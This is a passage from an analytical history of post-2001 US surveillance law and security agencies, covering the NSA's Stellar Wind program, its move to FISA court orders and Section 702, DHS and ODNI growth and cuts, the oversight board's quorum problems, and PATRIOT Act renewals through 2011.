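FISA allowed the president to conduct surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war, so it was hard to maintain that the statute did not cover wartime surveillance. This was a serious gap in the argument, and Patrick Philbin, who took over the work when Yoo left in 2003, noticed that Yoo's opinions never mentioned the rule. The Justice Department's inspector general later found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the government had relied on a single lawyer, and concluded that the lack of review had contributed to a factually flawed analysis. The NSA could not have corrected the analysis, because when its general counsel asked to see the opinion, Addington refused and read him only a few paragraphs over a secure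 telephone.

### The confrontation of March 2004

Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and reviewed the program with Philbin. They concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing and so could not justify it. By March 2004 they believed they could support three of the four kinds of collection. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the exception was the bulk collection of internet metadata, because the way the agency collected it violated FISA and the criminal wiretap law.

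The program's authorization was to expire on March 11. On March 4 Ashcroft agreed with his deputy, James Comey, that the program had legal problems. Hours later Ashcroft fell seriously ill. Comey became acting attorney general and refused to approve a renewal. On March 10 Cheney and other officials called congressional leaders to the White House without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. According to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, the consensus was that the program should continue.

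That evening Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the authorization in an envelope to the hospital where Ashcroft was in intensive care. Comey heard that they were coming and got there first, along with Goldsmith and Philbin. Comey later testified that Ashcroft stated his objections forcefully, then said they did not matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey.

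Bush signed the renewal the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter by hand. On March 12 Bush met Comey and Mueller separately. Comey thought from Bush's response that White House staff had not fully informed the president of the objections. Bush told Comey he needed only until May 6 and would shut the program down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. On March 19 Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped collecting it a week later.

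Congress had not changed FISA by May 6, but the program continued. That day Goldsmith and Philbin finished a new opinion that relied mainly on the Authorization for Use of Military Force of September 2001. Armies have always intercepted enemy messages, so in their view Congress had effectively exempted this surveillance from FISA when it authorized force. This theory was more modest than Yoo's because it relied on Congress's consent instead of a power to override Congress. But the Senate leaders who had kept the words "in the United States" out of the authorization probably did not think it permitted warrantless interception there.

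The Justice Department's refusal was the strongest internal resistance to the program, and Bush gave way only after several senior officials threatened to resign. The refusal stopped one of the four kinds of collection for less than four months.

### From presidential orders to court orders

After the March decision, the Justice Department directed NSA lawyers to find a basis in FISA for collecting internet metadata again. They chose the provision on pen registers, the kind of device police had used on one suspect's line in Smith v. Maryland. The government now asked to apply the provision to data links that carried many people's traffic. On July 14, 2004, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the FISA court's presiding judge, approved the request. She limited who could search the data, required logs of every search, and forbade the NSA to single out an American solely for speech or other activity that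 the First Amendment protects. The judge later learned that the agency had broken its own proposed limits from the first day, and she renewed the order reluctantly.

The government sought court approval for collecting phone metadata because of a newspaper report. On December 16, 2005, The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. Bush confirmed this the next day, but only for people with known links to al Qaeda and related groups. One telephone company that had been supplying phone records voluntarily then wanted a court order compelling it to do so. The government applied for an order under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act on May 23, 2006, and the FISA court granted it the next day, so the NSA's collection continued without interruption.

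In its application, the government acknowledged that nearly all the records would belong to people the FBI was not investigating, but argued that the records were still relevant to the FBI's terrorism investigations. It said it could find an unknown terrorist only by tracing his contacts, and could trace them only if it held everyone's records. This correctly describes how the technique works, but the argument applies equally well to any large collection of data in which a terrorist might appear, so the word "relevant" no longer excludes much. Fifteen judges approved orders of this kind over the following seven years, after hearing only the government's side. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that the collection was not completely unknown before 2013, because journalists had reported on it and people had sued over it.

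Content collection was the hardest part to convert. FISA orders normally name a "facility", meaning a particular phone number or email address, and a judge finds probable cause for each. In December 2006 the government asked the court to treat whole gateways and cable landing points as facilities. NSA officials would then decide which numbers and addresses to monitor, and the court would review their choices afterward. Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this in January 2007 for people abroad but not for people in the United States. When the order came up for renewal, another judge, Roger Vinson, refused. He held that FISA required a judge to find probable cause and that only Congress could change this requirement.

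The government went back to a more traditional application, and the number of foreign phone numbers and addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 under the president's program to 3,000. The administration then asked Congress for the change Vinson had said it needed. On August 5, 2007, Bush signed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the NSA collect, without individual court orders, the communications of people reasonably believed to be abroad. It expired early in 2008, and on July 10 Bush signed its replacement, the FISA Amendments Act, which contained Section 702.

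| Kind of data | New legal basis | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata | FISA pen register order, July 2004 | Justice Department's refusal |
| Phone metadata | Section 215 order, May 2006 | Press disclosure and a company's demand for a court order |
| Content, targets abroad | FISA order, January 2007; Protect America Act, August 2007; Section 702, July 2008 | Justice Department's search for a firmer basis, then Judge Vinson's ruling |
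| Content, targets in the US | Individual FISA orders, January 2007 | Judge Howard's refusal to approve anything broader |

### How the phone records program worked

Under Section 215, the FISA court ordered telephone companies to send the NSA the metadata of all their customers' calls, including local ones, every day. The court renewed the order about every ninety days. The resulting collection covered the calls of most Americans, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures.

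The NSA kept each record for five years. To search the database, an analyst had to start from a particular phone number, called a seed, and show a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with one of the terrorist groups in the court's order. This required specific facts, not just a hunch, but the standard was lower than the probable cause needed for a wiretap. A small group of senior NSA officials decided whether each seed met the standard, and the court did not review seeds individually.

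The search method was called contact chaining. The computer listed every number that had been in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and, if the analyst wanted, every number in contact with that second group. The NSA calls each step a hop. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a 2020 report why one hop may not be enough. If a suspect never calls a terrorist leader directly but both call the same go-between, the first hop from the suspect shows only an unfamiliar number, and the second reveals the leader.

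The same feature makes the number of people reached grow very quickly. If each person has 100 contacts who have not already appeared in the chain, the first hop reaches 100 people, the second reaches 10,000, and the third reaches 1,000,000. One suspicious phone number brings in 1,010,100 people, 99 percent of them at the third hop. About 300 such numbers would reach as many people as lived in the United States in 2006, if their chains never overlapped.

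In practice, chains overlap because people who know each other share contacts, which makes the true totals smaller. But many phone numbers have far more than 100 contacts. Figures from a later, narrower program give a rough check. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that in one year, 14 court orders that allowed only two hops produced 434 million records involving more than 19 million phone numbers. That is well over a million numbers per order, which the assumption of 100 contacts would reach only at the third hop. NSA analysts under Stellar Wind had rarely gone beyond two hops because they did not find it useful, although the court's orders allowed three.

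When the NSA found something suspicious in a chain, it sent the number to the FBI. The records contained no names, so under Stellar Wind the FBI used national security letters to get the names. Agents then searched databases and sometimes interviewed the subscriber. Most leads had no connection to terrorism, and after 2013 the value of the Section 215 program became a central dispute.

The suspicion test was the main protection for everyone whose records were in the database, and for more than two years the NSA did not fully apply it. Each day its computers compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, most of which nobody had checked against the test. The Justice Department reported this to the court in January 2009. The violation came to light because of court supervision, and might never have done so under secret presidential orders. In March the court wrote that it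 had lost confidence in the government's compliance and required the government to get court approval for each search, except in emergencies. Despite so basic a violation, the court let the bulk collection continue because the government had repeatedly told it that the records were vital to national security.

### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702 the FISA court approves general procedures rather than individual targets. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification setting out the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the government has collected. If the court finds that these comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, it approves the certification for up to a year. NSA analysts then select the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States.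 The government sends directives to American companies, and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

Congress had thus given up the requirement that Vinson said only a judge could satisfy. It also dropped the link to terrorism. Stellar Wind's content collection had required probable cause of a connection to terrorism, apart from the early exception for Afghanistan. Under Section 702, the government need only expect a target to have foreign intelligence, which can concern weapons, spying or another government's plans. The five inspectors general described the authority Congress granted as broader than the secret program's.

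The collection works in two ways. In the first, the government gives an email address or similar identifier to an internet company, and the company hands over the messages sent to and from that account. In the second, the companies that run the main internet cables filter their traffic and hand over the messages that contain a target's identifier. The second method can collect messages between foreigners who use no American email service, because so much of the world's traffic passes through the United States. Hayden had called access to such traffic "the real gold" of Stellar Wind.

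Americans cannot lawfully be targets, but their messages enter the database in several ways. When an American writes to a target, the government collects that message along with the target's others. The NSA may also target an American it mistakenly believes is a foreigner abroad. Until 2017, the cable route also picked up messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if neither party was a target. Once the government has lawfully collected a message, officials can find it by searching for the American's name or address.

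The NSA's general counsel had made the best case for the law in a letter of February 2006. He argued that the government was spending its time on court orders for foreigners who were mostly talking to other foreigners, which protected no American's privacy and was never the purpose of the 1978 Act. He was right about those conversations, but the calls Hayden's staff had most wanted in 2001 had one end in the United States. The government would need an individual FISA order to target the person at that end, but under Section 702 it can listen to the same conversation without one by targeting the foreigner at the other end.

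### Immunity for the companies

By 2008 the telephone companies faced dozens of customer lawsuits over their help with Stellar Wind. The FISA Amendments Act required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request describing the program as authorized by the president and "determined to be lawful". The NSA's 147 letters had described the program in essentially those terms. The statute did not specify who must have made the determination, so it covered the weeks in March 2004 when the acting attorney general refused to make it and the White House counsel made it instead.

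Supporters of immunity argued that companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, and that punishing them would make others hesitate to help after the next attack. But fear of liability had been one of the few outside checks on the program. It kept one internet company from joining, led another to demand a letter from the attorney general, and apparently brought the phone records before a court in 2006. Immunity also ended the lawsuits most likely to produce a public ruling on whether the companies' cooperation had been legal. The same act did, however, order the inspectors general to investigate the program.

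### Legalization instead of an end

A Justice Department lawyer, a telephone company and a federal judge each refused at some point to continue as before. Each time, officials looked for another legal basis for the same collection without deciding whether the country still needed the program. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized the department for waiting too long to move to FISA, because the program had become "less a temporary response" to September 11 and more a permanent tool. Newsday (2026) likewise described Section 702 as an effort to codify key parts of Bush's program.

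The new legal bases imposed limits that the presidential orders had lacked, including outside approval, restrictions on access and regular reports. They also made the surveillance harder to end. A new president could have ended Stellar Wind by not signing the next renewal, whereas ending the later programs would have meant giving up powers that Congress had granted and judges had approved. Surveillance could also continue after the statute authorizing it expired. In 2008, after the Protect America Act had lapsed, the FISA court ruled that a directive issued under the act was still binding on a company that had resisted it.

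The only part of Stellar Wind that dwindled was the interception of content from phone numbers and addresses inside the United States. Judge Howard had insisted on the ordinary FISA procedure for these, which required a judge to find probable cause for each one. The NSA was targeting few of them by then, so the loss was small, but its staff complained that the paperwork slowed them down. By January 2009 the NSA was using the order for only one phone number or address, and it handed responsibility to the FBI.

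## The new security agencies, 2001 to 2026

While the NSA ran Stellar Wind in secret, Congress publicly created new security agencies, each in response to a particular failure. In 2001 airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers, and the rules allowed short knives on board. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed on November 19, 2001, made a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responsible for screening. The agency had 13 employees in January 2002 and about 60,000 a year later.

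Bush at first resisted creating a new department for domestic security and relied on a White House adviser instead. He changed his mind in June 2002, and that November the Homeland Security Act merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. They included the TSA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, and the customs and immigration services. Supporters argued that nobody had been in charge of protecting the country's borders, airports and ports as a whole. The FBI, the CIA and the NSA stayed outside the department, even though the government had failed to find the hijackers Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar in time largely because the FBI and CIA hadn't shared what they knew.

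Congress took up that problem two years later. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA and was also supposed to lead the other intelligence agencies, but he had little control over their money or staff. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a separate Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, as the commission that investigated the attacks had recommended. It also gave a basis in law to the National Counterterrorism Center, which Bush had set up that August to combine the agencies' reporting on terrorism.

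In April 2001, an Oklahoma trooper gave al-Hazmi a speeding ticket with no way of learning that the CIA knew him as an al Qaeda operative. After the attacks, states began setting up fusion centers, offices where local police and federal analysts could share such information. A 2007 law made federal support for the centers official.

| Body | At the start | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| TSA | About 60,000 staff, $5 billion (2003) | Over 60,000 staff, about $11 billion (2025) |
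| Department of Homeland Security, including the TSA | About 170,000 staff, $37 billion (2003) | Over 260,000 staff, more than $100 billion (2025) |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence, including the counterterrorism center | Up to 500 new posts, plus transferred and borrowed staff; budget classified | Fewer than 1,000 staff (November 2026); budget classified |
| Fusion centers | About 40 operating (2007) | About 80 |

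The Department of Homeland Security's budget has grown by more than half, adjusted for inflation. The cost of the fusion centers is unknown. When a Senate subcommittee asked in 2012 how much federal money they had received, the department's estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Congress gave none of these bodies an end date, so they never faced periodic renewal votes, as the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers did.

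### How the work changed

The Department of Homeland Security has enforced immigration law from the beginning, because Congress moved the immigration service into it from the Justice Department. Deportation therefore became the work of a department founded to stop terrorists, although very few of the people it deports have any link to terrorism. In July 2025 Congress added about $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement over several years. Roughly $75 billion of that went to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose ordinary budget was about $10 billion a year.

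Data collected to stop hijackers has also been used for immigration enforcement. The TSA receives the name of every airline passenger to check it against terrorist watchlists. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that the agency had been sending passenger lists to ICE several times a week so that agents could find people with deportation orders and arrest them at the airport.

Official reviews and court rulings document another change of purpose, in Portland, Oregon, in the summer of 2020. Protests there over the police killing of George Floyd lasted for months, and some participants attacked the federal courthouse. The Homeland Security Act had moved the guards of federal buildings into the new department and let its secretary assign other employees to help them. This clause drew little attention in 2002, but in 2020 the department used it to send border agents and other officers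 to Portland, far from any land border. The department's inspector general counted 755 officers deployed between June and August, at a cost of about $12.3 million. He concluded in 2021 that the deployment was lawful but that some of the officers lacked the required training.

The department also had an intelligence office, which Congress had created to analyze terrorist threats. Its staff compiled dossiers on people arrested at the protests, including information about their associates. They circulated three intelligence reports on two journalists who had published leaked department documents. The department's lawyers reviewed the episode in January 2021 and found that the office's acting head had told staff to describe the violence as inspired by "antifa", a loose left-wing movement, although analysts lacked the evidence to say so. Some employees had objected to the work at the time.

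Institutions outside the department prompted most of the corrections. The acting secretary stopped the reports on journalists after The Washington Post revealed them, and reassigned the official responsible. In *Index Newspapers v. United States Marshals Service*, a federal judge barred officers from using force to disperse journalists and legal observers, and an appeals court left his order in place.

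The government had good reason to protect a courthouse under attack, and the episode was far smaller than COINTELPRO. But it followed the course the Church Committee had described, in which the targets shift from people with bombs to people with picket signs. It needed no new law, because the powers Congress gave the department in 2002 were so broad that officials only had to decide that protesters threatened homeland security.

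### The case for the agencies

On the 25th anniversary of the attacks, former intelligence officials described a country better equipped to disrupt terrorist plots but still struggling with the costs of its response (DiMolfetta, 2026, *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats*). There is solid evidence that the country is better equipped. In September 2001 the aviation authorities' no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list of suspected terrorists had about 60,000. The National Counterterrorism Center now maintains a central database that combines such information. New America, a Washington research institute, counted 107 people killed by jihadists in the United States in the two decades after September 11, a small fraction of the number many officials feared in 2001.

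It is harder to say how much credit the new agencies deserve. British police broke up the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and a Saudi tip exposed the bombs that al Qaeda's Yemeni branch hid in printer cartridges in 2010. The FBI and NSA, which both predate 2001, led much of the work at home. Stronger cockpit doors and the war against al Qaeda also made another attack like September 11 less likely.

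The agencies' results are mixed. TSA officers found 6,678 guns at checkpoints in 2024, but in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned an American embassy, and his name was in the central database, but nobody had added it to the no-fly list. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. A Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of fusion center reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

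That evidence supports the shared watchlist much more strongly than the agencies as a whole. It also cannot measure deterrence, since a plot abandoned because of airport screening would leave no trace.

### The oversight board

The 2004 act also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The September 11 commission had wanted someone to protect civil liberties across the government as its security powers grew. The first board was part of the Executive Office of the President, and the president could dismiss its members at will. They took office in March 2006, more than four years after the PATRIOT Act. One of them resigned the following year after White House staff heavily edited the board's first report.

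Congress responded in 2007 by making the board an independent agency. Its five members would be confirmed by the Senate and serve six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The old members left in January 2008. According to the dates in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Board Members*, no new members arrived until August 2012, and the first full-time chairman started on May 27, 2013. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), a lack of cooperation between the parties delayed appointments under both Bush and Obama. The board therefore had no members when Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008, or when the Justice Department told the FISA court about the NSA's alert list six months later.

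Board members can read classified files, interview officials, and ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. They cannot stop a program or punish anyone. Their influence comes from publishing what they find, as they did in 2014 with the phone records program. The board needs three members to conduct official business. Its membership dates show that it lacked a quorum until 2012, for most of 2017 and 2018, and for about seven months from July 2021, and that it has lacked one since January 2025. It has had a quorum for about ten of the nearly nineteen years since January 2008.

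The latest gap began in January 2025, when President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. It is the only gap that a president created by firing members. Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They argued that Congress had deliberately insulated the board from presidential control by adding fixed terms and deleting the language that had members serve at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Judge Reggie Walton agreed in May 2025. He wrote that unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

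On July 1 an appeals court suspended his order. *DC Circ. OKs Trump Firing Of Privacy Board Dems, For Now* (Varona, 2025) reported that the court suggested the members could not claim protection because they do not decide cases as judges do. The court then waited for the Supreme Court to rule on a similar firing at the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the justices held that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board members' case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged it to rule for them. Their chances look poor, and if they lose, Congress will find it hard to protect a similar board in the future, because the obstacle will be the Constitution rather than the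 wording of the statute.

The board has continued to publish since losing its quorum, because rules it had adopted in October 2024 let the staff issue reports without one. In April 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the staff issued a report that praised the program and warned that the FBI might be searching the program's data for Americans too rarely. Critics dismissed the report as the work of one member who supports the administration, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). That is a little unfair to the staff. A later report, listed in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Events and Press*, criticized the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats for lacking rigor. Still, Congress designed the board to make members of both parties deliberate, and with only one member left,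 nobody on it can dissent.

### Cutting the intelligence director's office

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is the clearest test of whether a government can shrink an agency created after September 11. Some Republicans had long called it bloated. It had just over 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025. That August its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would cut the staff by more than 40 percent.

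In June 2026, as Gabbard was leaving, Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, to run the office temporarily. Pulte had no intelligence experience. Trump said of the office, "I'd like to see it smaller," and added that many of its staff should not be there (Banco, 2026, *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, warned Pulte against using a temporary appointment to make lasting changes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*), but he went ahead with them.

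In the first round of cuts, Pulte fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. By July 28 he was on a fifth round and announced a 30 percent staff reduction, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. Later that day the Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, by 51 votes to 47.

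By November the office had fewer than 1,000 employees, according to NBC News reporting cited in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). So a president can cut a post-2001 agency by more than half in under two years without a new law, which is an exception to the claim that security institutions only grow. But Congress has not repealed the 2004 act, and a later president could fill the posts again. Many of those who left had been on loan from other spy agencies and went back to them, so the government's intelligence workforce shrank by less than the office did.

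In explaining the cuts, Trump complained about the office's size and about staff who had served under Obama and Biden. He did not argue that the terrorist emergency was over, and his administration was expanding immigration enforcement at the same time. The office mainly coordinates other agencies and does little spying of its own, so cutting it did not reduce what the government may collect. The cuts may have weakened the reform most directly aimed at the failure to share information before September 11.

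Clayton has partly changed course since taking over in August. He stopped several of his predecessors' projects and wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions, including coordination, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). He has also asked some of the borrowed staff to come back, though NBC's sources did not know how many. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that in late November he also became acting national cyber director, the White House official in charge of cyber policy.

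## Renewal of the temporary powers before 2013, and explanations for it

The new agencies did not need Congress to renew them, but the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers did. Sixteen sections were due to expire on December 31, 2005, along with a "lone wolf" power that Congress had added in 2004. The lone wolf power allowed FISA surveillance of a foreigner suspected of international terrorism without evidence tying him to any group or government. Between December 2005 and May 2011, Congress extended some or all of these powers seven times and let none of them lapse.

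### The first deadline

House and Senate negotiators agreed in December 2005 on a bill that would make fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. The other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, would be extended for four years. The House passed the bill on December 14. Two days later, its supporters in the Senate needed 60 votes to end debate and got 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Blocks the Renewal of Patriot Act*. The official count was 52 to 47 because the Republican leader then switched his vote so that he could call for a second vote.

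That morning The New York Times had revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat who had been undecided the night before, told reporters that the article "greatly influenced my vote", according to Time. Several other senators said much the same. But a bipartisan group had organized opposition to the bill before the article appeared, and the bill fell seven votes short, so the disclosure may only have widened the margin.

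The two sides argued over who would be blamed if the powers lapsed. The Washington Times (2005) reported President Bush as saying that "the terrorist threat to America will not expire on that schedule". eWeek quoted Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, who imagined an attack after the deadline and said, "We will have to answer to that". Russ Feingold replied that Republican leaders would be responsible, because they were blocking a short extension that could easily pass. Kyl also warned that the wall between intelligence agents and prosecutors would go back up on January 1. His warning was doubtful after the court of review's 2002 ruling, and a lapse would not have affected investigations already open.

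The White House had said Bush would not sign a three-month extension. On December 21 the Senate passed a six-month extension, the House cut it to five weeks, and Bush signed it. A second five-week extension followed in February. In March 2006 the Senate approved the negotiated bill by 89 to 10, with Schumer voting in favor. A companion bill made three modest changes.

| Signed | House vote | Senate vote | Made permanent | New expiry date | Safeguards added |
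|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2005 | No recorded vote | No recorded vote | Nothing | February 3, 2006 | None |
| February 3, 2006 | Voice vote | 95–1 | Nothing | March 10, 2006 | None |
| March 9, 2006 | 251–174; companion bill 280–138 | 89–10; companion bill 95–4 | 14 of 16 sections | December 31, 2009 | Court challenges to national security letters and gag orders; a relevance test for business records; audits |
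| December 19, 2009 | 395–34 | 88–10 | Nothing | February 28, 2010 | None |
| February 27, 2010 | 315–97 | Voice vote | Nothing | February 28, 2011 | None |
| February 25, 2011 | 279–143 | 86–12 | Nothing | May 27, 2011 | None |
| May 26, 2011 | 250–153 | 72–23 | Nothing | June 1, 2015 | None |
| December 30, 2012 (Section 702) | 301–118 | 73–23 | Nothing | December 31, 2017 | None |

Congress added all the safeguards in the one renewal it seriously fought over. One was a stricter test for business records, which Liu (2021) describes in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. Instead of just stating a purpose, the FBI had to give the court facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. Eleven weeks after Bush signed that change, the government relied on the word "relevant" to ask for nearly everyone's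 phone records.

From 2006, only three powers still had an end date: roving wiretaps, business records and the lone wolf provision. Congress extended them through bills on other subjects. In December 2009 it used the annual defense spending bill, so the lopsided votes that month are weak evidence of members' views on surveillance. In May 2011 it used a bill on small business programs, as the Congressional Record (2011) shows. A Senate committee had approved new limits in the autumn of 2009, but the full Senate never voted on them. Two months after the failed bombing of a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, Congress extended the powers for a year without changes.

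Support in the Senate fell from 99 percent of those voting on the original Act to 90 percent on the 2006 renewal and 76 percent on the May 2011 extension. In February 2011, House leaders tried to pass an extension under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and 26 Republicans helped defeat it. The House passed it under ordinary rules six days later. That May, President Obama was in France as the deadline approached, so he had a machine in Washington sign the bill shortly before midnight to keep the powers from lapsing even for a few hours.

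In its *FISA Sunsets Reauthorization Act of 2011* (2011), the House Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the government had never used one of those powers, the lone wolf provision, but called it a crucial tool and proposed making it permanent. An unused power can be worth keeping for emergencies, but by that reasoning no record of use or disuse could ever justify repeal. The committee also voted down, 11 to 20, an amendment that would have brought all three powers back for review at the end of 2014. The final law kept an end date on all of them.

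### The audit of national security letters

National security letters had been permanent since 2001, so no deadline required Congress to review them. But the fight over renewing the temporary powers gave members the leverage to do so, and the 2006 renewal ordered an audit. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published it in 2007 as *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters*.

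The FBI made about 8,500 requests by letter in 2000. After the Act loosened the rules, it made about 39,000 in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005. One letter can contain many requests. The 2004 peak is explained by a single investigation in which the FBI used nine letters to request information on about 11,100 phone numbers. Among requests where the FBI recorded whether the person under investigation was an American or permanent resident, the share from investigations of such people rose from about 39 percent to 53 percent in two years.

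Even these totals were too low. The auditors compared the FBI's central database with case files in four field offices and found 22 percent more requests in the files. Late data entry alone had kept almost 4,600 requests out of the classified reports to Congress. The first public report was even less complete. It gave 9,254 requests for 2005, because the law excluded most kinds of request from the public count.

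The auditors read 77 investigative files and found 22 unreported possible violations in 17 of them. The whole FBI had reported only 26 over the same three years. Some were serious, such as demands for full credit reports in a spying case, when the law allowed such demands only in terrorism cases. Ten were mistakes by companies that sent records the FBI had not asked for. The auditors had picked the files by judgment, not at random, so the rate may not hold for the whole FBI, but they saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual. They found no deliberate violations in the files, and blamed confusion and poor guidance. The FBI did not issue comprehensive instructions on which violations to report until November 2006, five years after the Act.

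The practice at FBI headquarters is harder to attribute to confusion. Between 2003 and 2005, a counterterrorism unit there sent three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" asking for records on about 3,000 phone numbers. These were not national security letters, which the signers had no authority to issue. In the exigent letters, the unit cited an emergency and said that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to prosecutors. The unit sent many of them when there was no emergency. The auditors checked 25 of the letters and could not confirm that a subpoena request existed for any of them. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and spent nearly two years advising the unit to fix it.

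Agents valued the national security letters, which helped them trace money, support wiretap applications and clear people of suspicion. Some called the letters "our bread and butter". The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also stressed the pressure on the FBI, which was rebuilding itself while pursuing constant threats. The audit therefore did not justify abolishing the letters, but it showed that the FBI had not reliably followed even a light requirement of one signature and a statement of relevance, and Congress had learned this only because it asked. None of the extensions from 2009 to 2011 tightened the rules on the letters.

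### The warning of May 2011

Audits of this kind could not help the public understand Section 215, because the government had classified its interpretation of the law. Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, two Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, knew the interpretation but could not disclose it. On May 26, 2011, hours before the extension passed, Wyden told the Senate that when Americans discovered how the government had interpreted the PATRIOT Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public*, 2011). He said it was almost as if there were two PATRIOT Acts, and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered.

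Wyden argued that the CIA's domestic spying, the NSA's copying of telegrams, the Iran-Contra arms sales and Stellar Wind had each rested on a secret interpretation of the law, and that each had damaged trust in the agencies when it became public. He accepted that sources and methods had to stay secret, but said voters could not judge a law if they were not allowed to know what it meant.

Udall came closer to revealing the secret. That week he warned of unfettered access to data such as "a cellphone company's phone records", according to Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*. Asked about this, the Justice Department pointed to March testimony in which its top national security official had described hotel, car rental and driver's license records. Section 215 was used to obtain such records, but the testimony did not reveal a program that collected records of most Americans'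 calls.

Wyden and Udall had proposed making the attorney general publish the legal interpretation without describing any program. They withdrew the amendment the same day in exchange for promises recorded in the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011). The committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, promised a hearing, and the majority leader promised to work for a vote by the end of September if the hearing did not settle the matter. Feinstein called the question "serious and important" but wanted it handled inside the committee. The interpretation stayed secret until 2013. When Section 702 came up for renewal in December 2012, Wyden asked for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the program collected, and the Senate rejected the request, 43 to 52.

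### Why the powers lasted

One explanation is that the powers worked and Congress was right to keep them. This is plausible for some of the fourteen sections, such as the one allowing investigators to share wiretap information, which had few determined opponents. It is less plausible for a power that nobody had used, or for one whose main use most legislators did not know about. Scholars of emergencies offer more general explanations, which lead to different expectations for the years after 2013.

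Robert Higgs, an economic historian, proposed the best-known of these explanations in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He studied the growth of American government through two world wars and the Depression, mostly in economic regulation. In each crisis the government took new powers, and afterward it gave up some of them but remained larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs says this ratchet occurs because new agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have, courts leave precedents behind, and the public gets used to a larger government and stops objecting. The next crisis then starts from a higher level. On this account, we should expect the government to give up some surveillance powers after 2013 but keep a large share of them.

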